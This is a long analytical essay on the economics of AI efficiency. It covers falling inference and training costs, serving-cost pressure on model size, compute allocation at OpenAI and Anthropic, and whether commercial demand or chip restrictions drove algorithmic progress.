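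Even the annual rate depends on the baseline model. Suppose a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at a factor of 2 relative to a dense transformer. Growing training budgets applied to one old invention can therefore produce a steady rate of "algorithmic progress". Epoch AI could not check this with its own benchmark data because, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, the available baseline models did not cover a wide enough range of training budgets.

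### The price of a fixed score

Prices offer a more recent measure, and one that includes savings in serving. In *The Price of Progress*, the study of token prices from the mixture-of-experts section, Gundlach and colleagues calculated what it cost to run models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025, and then fitted

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · log(P / (1 − P)) + β₂ · t

P is the share of questions the model answers correctly and t is time in years. The term in P accounts for quality, so β₂ shows how the cost changes among models that do equally well. On GPQA-Diamond β₂ is about −1.67, which means that the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The main results use only models that no earlier model had matched on both score and cost:

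| Benchmark | All models, fall per year | Open models | Open models, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 4.6 times | 3.2 times |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 times | 4.7 times | 3.3 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 4.7 times | too few models | too few models |

The last two columns are meant to isolate the technical part of the decline. Hosts compete to serve open models, so falling margins should explain little of the decline in their prices. The study also assumes that hardware costs fall by 30% a year and divides that out, which leaves a decline of about threefold a year attributed to algorithms.

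These estimates are uncertain. For GPQA-Diamond, the estimated 3.2-fold yearly fall in cost has a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. It also depends on selecting the best-value models. Among all open models on the same test, cost fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the interval includes an increase in cost. For SWE-bench Verified, the data are consistent with no fall.

"Algorithms" here means everything except hardware and competition, including more efficient attention, better serving software, and training data that lets a smaller model reach the same score. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts the threefold rate but attributes most of it to distillation. If so, much of the fall in cost comes from small models matching large ones that already existed. The price data offer some support for this, because cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold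 for the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts may play a larger part among the more capable models.

None of the datasets behind these studies separates efficiency gains by motive. A better attention mechanism counts the same whether its inventor wanted to reduce a serving bill, speed up training or publish a paper. The threefold rate therefore cannot be attributed to commercial pressure.

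### Why the price estimates differ so much

An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends*, found that prices per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. It did not measure the cost of a whole test, so it missed the extra tokens that reasoning models use. *The Price of Progress* counts those tokens. Its data also start later, and prices may have fallen unusually fast when the market was new.

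Epoch AI's newer report, *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), also measures the cost of completing tasks. It compares models, reasoning settings and token limits to find the cheapest way to reach each level of performance. According to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), the report estimates that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. That is slightly above the MIT study's range of 5- to 10-fold, but the estimate covers a longer period and allows more ways to save.

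Zhu, an economist at the Oxford Internet Institute, finds a much slower decline in the price per token. His index relates each model's list price to its estimated capability and the month. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price at constant capability fell by about 40% (1.7-fold) a year. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Half of the decline came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and the small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. From January to July 2026, the index did not fall.

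Part of the difference is that Zhu averages over all models on the market, while the other studies measure the best value available. His index also gives unused listings the same weight as popular ones. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, a related index fell 7-fold a year unweighted and about 21-fold when weighted by use. But selecting the cheapest models does not eliminate the difference, since the lowest token price among models above a fixed capability level fell only 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level.

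In August 2026 Zhu also published a result for the price per completed task, but he withdrew it in his revised paper, dated November. The uncertainty is so large that the price per task could have been rising or falling. His token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he had to apply to every earlier month, and the data include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's report. His index therefore neither supports nor contradicts the 13-fold estimate.

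His check of the underlying benchmarks suggests that in all these studies, prices may seem to fall partly because the tests have become easier for newer models. He could test nine of the ten benchmarks that tie his capability scale together for differences between older and newer models. Six showed a pattern expected if newer models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models but more than halved the estimated rate of price decline under two of his three statistical methods.

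### Catch-up and frontier progress

Efficiency gains differ greatly at the frontier and behind it. Catch-up progress is the fall in the training computation needed to match a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement over the best existing model that the largest developers can make by using better methods. Catch-up progress corresponds closely to the access effect, and only frontier progress is a performance effect.

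Estimates of catch-up progress are high. In December 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research organisation MIRI, estimated that the training computation needed for a given capability falls 60-fold a year. The median of the separate trends was 16-fold. It forecast a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a more cautious estimate of several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more.

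In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic agreed that threefold was too low but called 60× an overestimate. The critic argued that developers of later models are more likely to have trained with benchmarks in mind, that test questions leak into training data over time, and that later models have more reasoning training. The author accepted the first two points as important limitations but questioned the third, arguing that a better training method is algorithmic progress. But if a model scores higher because it writes longer answers, it also costs more to serve, which offsets part of the saving in training.

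At the frontier, computation seems to matter far more than shared methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes frontier progress over its sample period mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training computation. Algorithmic improvements available to everyone contributed a factor of 7.5. Meanwhile, the computation needed for modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. This is strong evidence that efficiency gains have done more to widen access than to raise frontier performance. Cheaper serving could still raise frontier performance indirectly if a company spends the savings on chips, but the study would count the result as more computation, not as algorithmic progress.

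Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, offer a theoretical reason why cheap models might keep closing the gap. One developer spends $1,000 on training each year, while the leader starts with the same budget and spends 3.57 times as much every year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. Loss falls according to

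L = 1070 · C^−0.155 + 1.7

Since neither loss can fall below 1.7, the leader gains less and less from its extra spending. With these numbers, the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years and shrinks to about 0.09 after ten.

The model assumes that better algorithms help both developers equally, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which has the same first author, finds that the biggest gains grow with the budget and so favour the leader. A small difference in loss can also matter a great deal in a task with many steps. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson doubt whether their conclusion holds for reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn skills beyond predicting human text.

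### Cheaper models close to the best in 2026

Some recent results do show cheaper models close behind much more expensive ones. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, reports the following averages:

| Model | Score | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 44.2% | $235 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.2% | $52 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39.0% | $39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1% | $88 |

GPT-6.1 Sol reached 93% of Astra's score at 22% of the cost. Sonnet beat Fable 5.1 by almost ten points at less than half the cost. Fable 5.2, a newer version, had the highest score and cost $105 per attempt, less than the most expensive model. Astra used fewer tokens than Sol, Sonnet or Fable 5.2, and its high cost comes from its price per token. These costs are what customers pay, and the developers' own costs could be closer together.

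The results for OpenAI's cheapest model are more mixed. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, the company's flagship from eleven weeks earlier, which cost five times as much per token. In OpenAI's own published results, Luna did better on 9 of 23 benchmarks and worse on 14. It did best on agent and professional tasks, where it beat GPT-5.5 on 7 of 10. But it scored only 41.3% on a test of recalling details from long texts, against 81.5% for GPT-5.5. A single average would hide this gap, which a customer with long documents would notice.

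### Do high inference costs last?

The cost of reaching a fixed score is falling, but the cost of reaching the best score has been rising. *The Price of Progress* found that running the best available model on its three benchmarks became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. Both trends can occur together because a better score may take more tokens. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, the best score costs ten times as much as before.

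Some of the improvement in scores also goes with higher spending. Among the best-value models on GPQA-Diamond, the odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) rose about 3.7-fold a year, but only about 2-fold at constant cost. On the regression's logarithmic scale, about half of the progress therefore accompanied higher spending. The share was smaller in mathematics and programming. Adjusting for cost made no difference to the trend among the seven models that set new records on GPQA-Diamond, but seven points are too few to separate the effects of time and spending. The estimate of about half may therefore not apply to the record-setters.

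Toby Ord expects rising costs to be a lasting burden. He argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to use longer chains of thought, so the developer has to pay for the improvement again with every request. On his reading of the o1 chart, performance rises half as steeply with reinforcement learning as with longer answers, so matching the effect of 100 times as many tokens through training alone would take 100², or 10,000, times as much training.

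Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI agrees with much of Ord's argument, including that new and harder tasks often require more steps and that spending more on each answer often helps more than further reinforcement learning. But he objects that Ord looked only at models that were the most capable at release. Once a capability exists, distillation, cheaper tokens and shorter reasoning quickly lower its cost. Anthropic, for example, made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Denain expects these cost reductions to slow eventually, because a model probably has to be above some minimum size to be a capable general agent.

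Ord and Denain are mostly describing different costs. Setting a new record has become more expensive, as Ord says, while matching an old one has become cheaper, as Denain says. They disagree about how much better reinforcement learning could get, and the price data weakly support Denain, because progress in mathematics and programming, where developers have used reinforcement learning most heavily, depended less on higher spending than progress on science questions did.

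Another test is to limit spending and see whether progress slows. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured the longest task that a model can complete more than half the time for a set fraction of what a human would cost. Progress was about as fast as without a limit. Redwood cautions that models still fail most long tasks and probably succeed on the ones that happen to be cheap. Even so, the result suggests that higher spending per task does not fully explain why models can now complete longer tasks.

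Denain's point matters more to customers than to the leading developer, because customers can often wait a year for a capability to become affordable. The leading developer has to pay for each new capability when it is most expensive, both in training and when it first offers the model to customers.

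## Does the need to serve cheaply hold the strongest models back?

A developer that expects many users has reason to build a smaller model than its training budget allows, and it must serve those users with chips that its researchers could otherwise use. Either could slow progress at the frontier. Scaling laws suggest that a moderate reduction in size delays progress by a few months and a large one by much more. Leading models did become smaller after GPT-4, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since trained very large ones despite the cost of serving them. Where estimates exist, research takes most of a developer's computing budget.

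### Why heavy use favours smaller models

The Chinchilla rule for dividing a training budget ignores the cost of running the finished model. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added that cost. They fix the quality of the model and look for the number of parameters N and training tokens D that minimise

6 · N · D + 2 · N · S

where S is the number of tokens, in prompts and answers, that the model will process for users. Quality depends on N and D through the Chinchilla formula for the loss:

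L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid. The next term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the last is the loss added by training on too little text. A smaller model can therefore match a larger one if it trains on enough extra text. This training costs more, but each token costs less to serve, so the best model size falls as S grows.

Accounting for serving changes the best model size little when a model will have few users. To match a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla design when serving 100 billion tokens, Sardana and colleagues recommend training a 6-billion-parameter model on 1.18 times as much text. To match a 30-billion-parameter design when serving 10 trillion tokens, they recommend 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times as much text, which reduces the total computation for training and serving by 28%.

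Counting operations understates the incentive, because chips use little of their arithmetic capacity when generating answers. The paper also estimates costs, assuming chips use 50% of that capacity in training and 1% in generation. At 2 trillion served tokens, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model needs only 1.3% more operations than the best alternative but costs 36% more than the cheapest one. Large batches raise utilisation well above 1%, so the extra cost would be smaller on a busy service.

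The developer also has to predict demand before training begins, and demand is hard to predict even at launch. For example, Anthropic expected demand for its Fable 5 model in June 2026 to be very high and "difficult to predict".

### Halving a 70-billion-parameter model

Sardana and colleagues used the coefficients from the Chinchilla paper, which were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original team's software had stopped before it found the best fit, and the paper had also rounded the results too much. The new fit is

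L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or 1.974. With 35 billion parameters, the middle term rises to 0.1037. Keeping the loss the same then requires the last term to fall to 0.0530, which takes about 3.65 trillion tokens. The table compares three models with the same predicted loss, with operations given in units of 10²³.

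| Parameters | Training tokens | Training alone | With 10 trillion served tokens | With 100 trillion served tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 | 19.9 | 146 |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 7.7 | 14.7 | 78 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 31 | 34 | 66 |

Training the 35-billion-parameter model takes 30% more computation, but serving it takes half as much. Dividing the extra training by the saving per token gives the point at which it becomes cheaper overall:

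(7.66 − 5.88) × 10²³ / (7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2.5 trillion served tokens

The utilisation figures above imply that an operation costs 50 times as much when a model is writing answers as when it is being trained. If so, about 50 billion output tokens are enough.

The smaller design sets the developer back by the extra 30% of training computation it needs. A developer with the same 7.7 × 10²³ operations and no interest in serving would train about 84 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens and reach a loss of 1.967 instead of 1.974. Epoch AI estimates that better training techniques and data cut the computation needed to develop a model threefold each year, so 30% is worth about three months of progress. Halving the model again, to 17.5 billion parameters, takes 5.2 times as much training computation as the 70-billion version, or about a year and a half of progress. This smallest model uses the least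 total computation of the three only after serving about 66 trillion tokens.

These figures depend heavily on the coefficients. With the original ones, the 35-billion-parameter model would need only 2.6 trillion tokens and take 8% less computation to train than Chinchilla, so the smaller model would involve no sacrifice. The new fit is better supported, since it implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, in line with the Chinchilla team's other two methods, while the original coefficients imply about 70.

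Reaching a given loss through very long training probably takes more compute than the formula predicts. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, using 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling throughout, and they found no sign that any model was too small to benefit from more text. But it fell more slowly than a formula fitted only to shorter runs would predict. The 17.5-billion-parameter model in the table would train on almost 1,700 tokens per parameter, well into that range. Developers nonetheless train small models this way. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

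### Leading models shrank after GPT-4

Between 2018 and 2023, OpenAI's largest models grew from 117 million parameters to an estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) argued that this trend had since reversed. He estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

Neither company had published these numbers, so Erdil estimated them from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million output tokens, and GPT-4 Turbo at no more than about 55 tokens a second for $30. He modelled the cost of running scaled-down copies of GPT-4 on rented chips and concluded that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size, though he said he could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The estimate for Sonnet is weaker, because a very well optimised service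 might have broken even serving the full GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price. The figure of 400 billion therefore depends largely on assuming that Anthropic charged a substantial margin. Open models give firmer evidence. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both did better than the original GPT-4 on a broad set of benchmarks.

Erdil gives four reasons for the change:

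- Demand jumped after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. This made it worthwhile to train smaller models for longer and to distil larger models into them.
- Developers moved from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's, which favours smaller models.
- Models began to reason at length before answering. If a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for each one the user sees, a cheap and fast token is worth much more.
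- Developers wanted to generate training text with their own models, which is another use for cheap tokens.

Only the surge in demand is purely about serving customers. The change of scaling law would have shrunk models even if nobody had used them, because it came from a better understanding of training. Longer reasoning and generated training text can both make the best model stronger. The smaller models of 2024 also outperformed GPT-4, so the frontier advanced even as the models there shrank. No one knows how much further it would have advanced with larger models.

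Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, partly because bigger models make better use of a large reasoning budget. But he expected serving costs to limit growth eventually. He estimated that serving a model with 100 trillion parameters on 2024 hardware would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens, at 10 to 20 tokens a second. That is close to the cost of hiring a person for the same work, and he guessed that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters would do better by reasoning for longer. If he is right, serving costs are most likely to hold back models with 100 trillion parameters, because few customers could justify buying their answers.

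### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025. It charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. At launch, the company said it might not keep offering the model to developers because it had to balance serving it against building future models. In April, it announced that it would stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers in July. The replacement, GPT-4.1, cost $2 and $8 per million tokens, and OpenAI said it matched or beat GPT-4.5 on many important tasks.

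Serving cost clearly helped to take GPT-4.5, a very large model, off the market, but it did not stop OpenAI from training the model. The loss to customers was also limited. OpenAI's much cheaper o3-mini, which reasoned at length before answering while GPT-4.5 did not, already scored far higher in mathematics.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably trained it with less computation than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first main model in the series to use less than its predecessor. Epoch argued that reinforcement learning on a smaller model had become the better investment, and that OpenAI had too little time to extend it to a very large model before competitors released theirs. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more computation again. By this explanation, OpenAI chose a smaller model as much for research reasons and deadlines as for serving costs. These reasons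 are hard to separate, because a model that is cheaper to serve is also cheaper to run during reinforcement learning. GPT-5 was stronger than GPT-4.5 on most tests, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what the same reinforcement learning would have achieved with a model the size of GPT-4.5.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos is a more recent test of whether serving costs hold back the strongest models. In March 2026, an error in Anthropic's publishing system exposed almost 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of the model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported for Fortune that Anthropic had finished training the model. In the draft, Anthropic described it as larger and more intelligent than its Opus models, which had been its most powerful. The company also said the model was expensive to run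 and not yet ready for general release.

Copies of the draft then appeared online. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release". The Decoder could not confirm that the copies were genuine, but they matched Fortune's account. Anthropic told Fortune that the files were early drafts.

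The draft also gave a safety reason for a slow release. Anthropic believed Mythos was far ahead of other models in cybersecurity and that attackers could use it, so it planned to give defenders access first. In April, the company released Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. When Anthropic explained that decision in June, it mentioned only safety, saying it had hoped to offer this level of capability to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough.

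The later versions help to separate the two explanations. In June Anthropic released one model under two names. Fable 5 was open to all customers, with safeguards that pass most requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went only to approved organisations. Both had the same price, less than half that of Mythos Preview. Prices have since fallen further:

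| Released | Models | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | more than $20 | more than $100 |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | $10 | $50 |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | $10 | $50 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | $8 | $40 |

The September versions kept the basic price, but Anthropic cut the charge by 75% for text the model has already processed, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports. This matters most for agents that reread a long history at every step. Tom's Hardware cites the company's estimate that a lower price and better efficiency made typical workloads about 25% cheaper without lowering margins. Franzen's (2026) *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that the November models also write up to 30% faster.

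Serving cost cannot explain why Mythos remains restricted, because Fable 5.2 is the same model at the same price and anyone can buy it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the restriction to the risk of cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. The reason for waiting in the months before June is harder to determine, because Anthropic more than halved the price and built new safeguards in that period, and either could explain the wait. The draft gave both reasons, so most likely safety determined who received Mythos Preview, and cost would have made a general release difficult anyway.

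A shortage of chips also limited access after the release. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, then charged subscribers separately for it until the company had enough capacity. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that even in November, some subscribers could spend at most half their weekly allowance on Fable. Anthropic advises customers to start with the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most work.

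Anthropic still trained Mythos, a larger model than its earlier ones, knowing that it would be costly to run, and had it working before it could offer it widely. High serving costs may have delayed general access by a few months, but they did not delay the capability itself unless Anthropic would otherwise have trained something even larger or trained Mythos sooner.

### How developers divide their chips

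Serving could also slow research by taking up chips that experiments need. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and about $2 billion on computing for serving. The table gives a newer comparison based on the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, though the division of Anthropic's spending is partly an estimate by Tom's Hardware.

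| | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computing | about $7 billion | $2.3 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Serving paying customers | about $2 billion for all serving | $1.0 billion (44%) | $2.4 billion (27%) |
| Training, research and internal use | about $5 billion (71%) | at least $1.2 billion (52%) | at least $5.9 billion (66%) |

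The categories do not match exactly. Anthropic's free users account for most of the remainder, and its research figure includes the cost of running Claude for its own staff. Even so, research took more computing than serving at both companies, and at Anthropic research's share grew even as sales rose rapidly. If serving customers had been taking computing away from research, that share should have fallen. Anthropic was short of chips throughout, so at least some customers waited while research expanded.

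Researchers may still have wanted more chips than they got, and Anthropic does not disclose how it allocates computing capacity. Competition for that capacity may intensify. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a May 2026 analysis that found demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to generate them.

Much less is known about whether serving work takes staff away from research. An engineer who spends a year making a model cheaper to serve cannot spend that year on a new training method, but no leading developer publishes how many of its staff do such work. The closest available evidence is Google's *Hear how the “Smoke Jumpers” team brings Gemini to billions of people* (2026), which describes a small group of engineers and product experts who handle the company's most complex AI launches. It does not give the group's exact size or indicate whether its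 members would otherwise do research. The two kinds of work also overlap, since software that speeds up generation for users can speed up reinforcement learning too.

### Training large models without selling them

A developer can train the strongest model it can, even if it can't afford to serve that model to customers. It can keep the model for its own use and distil it into smaller ones for customers. On the Latent Space podcast, Dean was asked whether Google was distilling from an unreleased model larger than Pro. He replied that the company has many kinds of models, including internal ones that are "not necessarily meant to be released or served", and added that Google can also distil from Pro.

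Dean's statement is evidence that Google works this way in some cases, but not that it has a stronger model in reserve, because he did not say that any internal model is larger or better than the ones on sale. A very expensive training run is also harder to justify when the model never reaches customers, since it has to recoup its cost through better small models or faster research. The company still has to pay to run the model to generate attempts for reinforcement learning and text for distillation, and both cost more with a larger model. Internal use therefore weakens the pressure to build small models but does not eliminate it.

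### When the smaller model gets new methods first

Small models can also speed up research. Halving the active parameters roughly halves the computation for each training token, so the same chips can test about twice as many ideas. This is valuable because experiments use so much of the budget. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of released models accounted for only a minority of OpenAI's research spending in 2024. But an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one, as happened with sparsity in OpenAI's Arrakis and with MiniMax's early hybrid attention.

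Google's Gemini 3 Flash is an example of new methods reaching a smaller model first. In December 2025, a month after the release of the larger Gemini 3 Pro, Flash scored 78.0% on the software-fixing test SWE-bench Verified, against 76.2% for Pro. A Google DeepMind researcher said Flash was more than a distilled Pro because it included progress in reinforcement learning for agent tasks that came too late for Pro. Flash's lead was nine problems out of 500, which could be chance, and Pro remained ahead on other tests, including difficult science questions.

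Anthropic's releases in the autumn of 2026 show the same thing on a larger scale, and also what happened next. Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.2 seven weeks after that. These are Anthropic's own results:

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 32.4% | 45.5% | 49.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 56.3% | 62.3% | 69.9% |
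| AutomationBench (business tasks) | 31.4% | 42.5% | 51.4% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 52.6% | 58.7% | 74.6% |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 17.9% | 21.3% | 41.3% |

Opus is the cheaper line. Fable is based on Mythos, which Anthropic described in the March draft as larger than the Opus models of the time. Opus 5.5 still overtook Fable 5.1 on all five tests, but Fable 5.2 then regained the lead and scored almost twice as high as Opus on the freelance projects. Anthropic has not published the models' sizes or what changed between them, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size. The results are consistent with the view that a cheap model can lead for a while because it gets better training sooner, and that a larger one is still worth building. If that view is right, a developer that stopped at the size it could serve most cheaply would have given up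 part of the later gain.

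## Would the same gains have come without products?

Most of the savings in training would probably have come without products, because a training run is expensive whether or not anyone buys the result. It is less clear whether decoding would have become cheaper, since laboratories had less need for this before reinforcement learning required them to generate large amounts of text themselves. The evidence comes from other industries, the reasons inventors gave, and the order of events.

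### Expensive inputs and large markets

In 1932 the economist John Hicks proposed the idea now called induced innovation, which is that inventors look for ways to use less of an input when it becomes relatively expensive. If wages rise faster than the price of machines, for example, a manufacturer has more reason to develop labour-saving machines.

Daron Acemoglu's later theory of directed technical change distinguishes two incentives. The price effect draws inventors towards inputs that are scarce and therefore expensive. The market-size effect draws them towards widely used inputs, because inventions for those inputs have more buyers. The two can conflict, since the market for a scarce input is small. In Acemoglu's model, the price effect is stronger if other inputs cannot easily replace the scarce one.

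A simplified formula shows how both effects apply to AI. If a method saves a share s of the computation in some task, it is worth

s · p · Q

a year, where p is the cost of an hour of chip time and Q is the number of hours the task uses. For a company that uses 100 million hours at $2 each, a 10% saving is worth $20 million. It is worth $40 million if chips become twice as expensive or if the company uses twice as many hours. Customers mainly increase Q. Chip restrictions increase p, but they can also reduce Q.

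Algorithmic improvements have an unusually large market. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, better software raises the output of every chip already in use, while better hardware only improves new chips. Lower serving costs can also increase the market for further savings. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) argues that cheaper tokens lead customers to adopt more complex agents, which use more tokens. If halving the price triples token use, total spending rises by 50%, but if token use rises by only 50%, spending falls by 25%.

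### Energy prices and patents

The energy crises of the 1970s provided a good test of Hicks's idea. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to measure how inventors responded to energy prices. In the working-paper version, Popp (1999) describes 22 groups of technologies, half of them for supplying energy, such as solar power, and half for using less of it, such as recovering industrial waste heat. For each group he estimated

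log(share of patents) = μ + λ · log(price this year) + ρ · log(price last year) + θ · log(φ) + other factors

The share is the group's fraction of all successful patent applications by Americans outside government in a given year. Using a share instead of a count removes the effect of general changes in how readily inventors patent their work. φ measures how useful existing knowledge is to new inventors, and Popp estimated it from citations in later patents.

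Both energy prices and existing knowledge had strongly significant positive effects on patenting. The response to prices was fast: patents in most groups followed the current year's price most closely. But patenting in most groups peaked in the late 1970s, while energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp suspected diminishing returns, with further inventions becoming harder to find. Leaving existing knowledge out of the calculation made the effect of prices look smaller than it was.

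Popp's result makes it plausible that expensive computation leads to more efficient algorithms, but it does not show that serving customers is the cause, because expensive chips raise the cost of training as well as serving. AI also lacks a clean natural experiment like the energy crises, because token prices fall partly as a result of the same inventions they might explain.

### Research that only needs a training budget

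Developers have created many methods that are worth using for their benefits to training alone. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Nine of them spread training over many chips, which a laboratory needs for any large model, even one with no customers. Others improve the optimiser, the training data or how compute is divided between parameters and training text. Only a few, such as grouped-query and latent attention, came from efforts to make models cheaper to run. However, the list covers only pretraining, so it leaves out most techniques that help only with serving.

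Barnett, who works at MIRI, also estimated how much computation each innovation took to develop. About half could have been developed with eight H100s, or with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, so a laboratory would not have needed commercial revenue to develop them. His figures understate what the research used because they leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. The computation behind new innovations is also rising about 2.5-fold a year.

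### Restrictions that increased research

A 2007 American rule provides evidence on what companies do when they lose access to foreign technology. It restricted sales to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft covered 77 product categories, but the government removed 18 before the rule took effect. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported restricted products with firms that had imported only products from the removed categories.

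Relative to the comparison group, the affected firms' imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. They also patented more in unrelated technologies, so they did more than copy the missing products. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in the affected technologies. The response came mainly from non-state firms.

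Officials considered military importance and the size of American exports when they chose the 18 removed categories, so the choice was not random. Liu and colleagues checked their results with other ways of matching firms. But patent counts cannot show whether the restricted firms ended up ahead of where they would have been with the imports, and none of the evidence concerns AI.

Several writers have made the same argument about AI chips. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* claims that "scarcity fosters innovation" and that the controls directly led Chinese companies to develop efficient training methods. Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek OCR* (2025) cites a researcher who has worked in both the US and China as saying that American laboratories prioritise scale because they have plenty of chips, while Chinese laboratories try to get the most out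 of each one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists faster algorithmic progress only as a possible side effect of the controls. None of these sources measures how much efficiency research would have happened without the restrictions.

### Why DeepSeek built latent attention

DeepSeek is the usual example of chip scarcity leading to efficiency, and the order of events fits that explanation. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) dates the decisive American restrictions on AI chips to October 2022. DeepSeek released V2, the first model with latent attention, in May 2024. V2's low price then set off a price war among Chinese developers, so the price war cannot have been the reason for latent attention.

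DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed his motives that July in an interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, which ChinaTalk translated in *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*. He said that a company that wanted to build applications could reasonably use the design of Meta's Llama, but that DeepSeek was aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and so needed designs that would produce stronger models with limited resources. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computation as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed half of this gap to weaker model designs and training and half to less efficient use of data.

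According to Liang, latent attention began with a young researcher who had studied how attention was evolving and wanted to design an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team, which took months to make it work. Liang did not mention customers. He said the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

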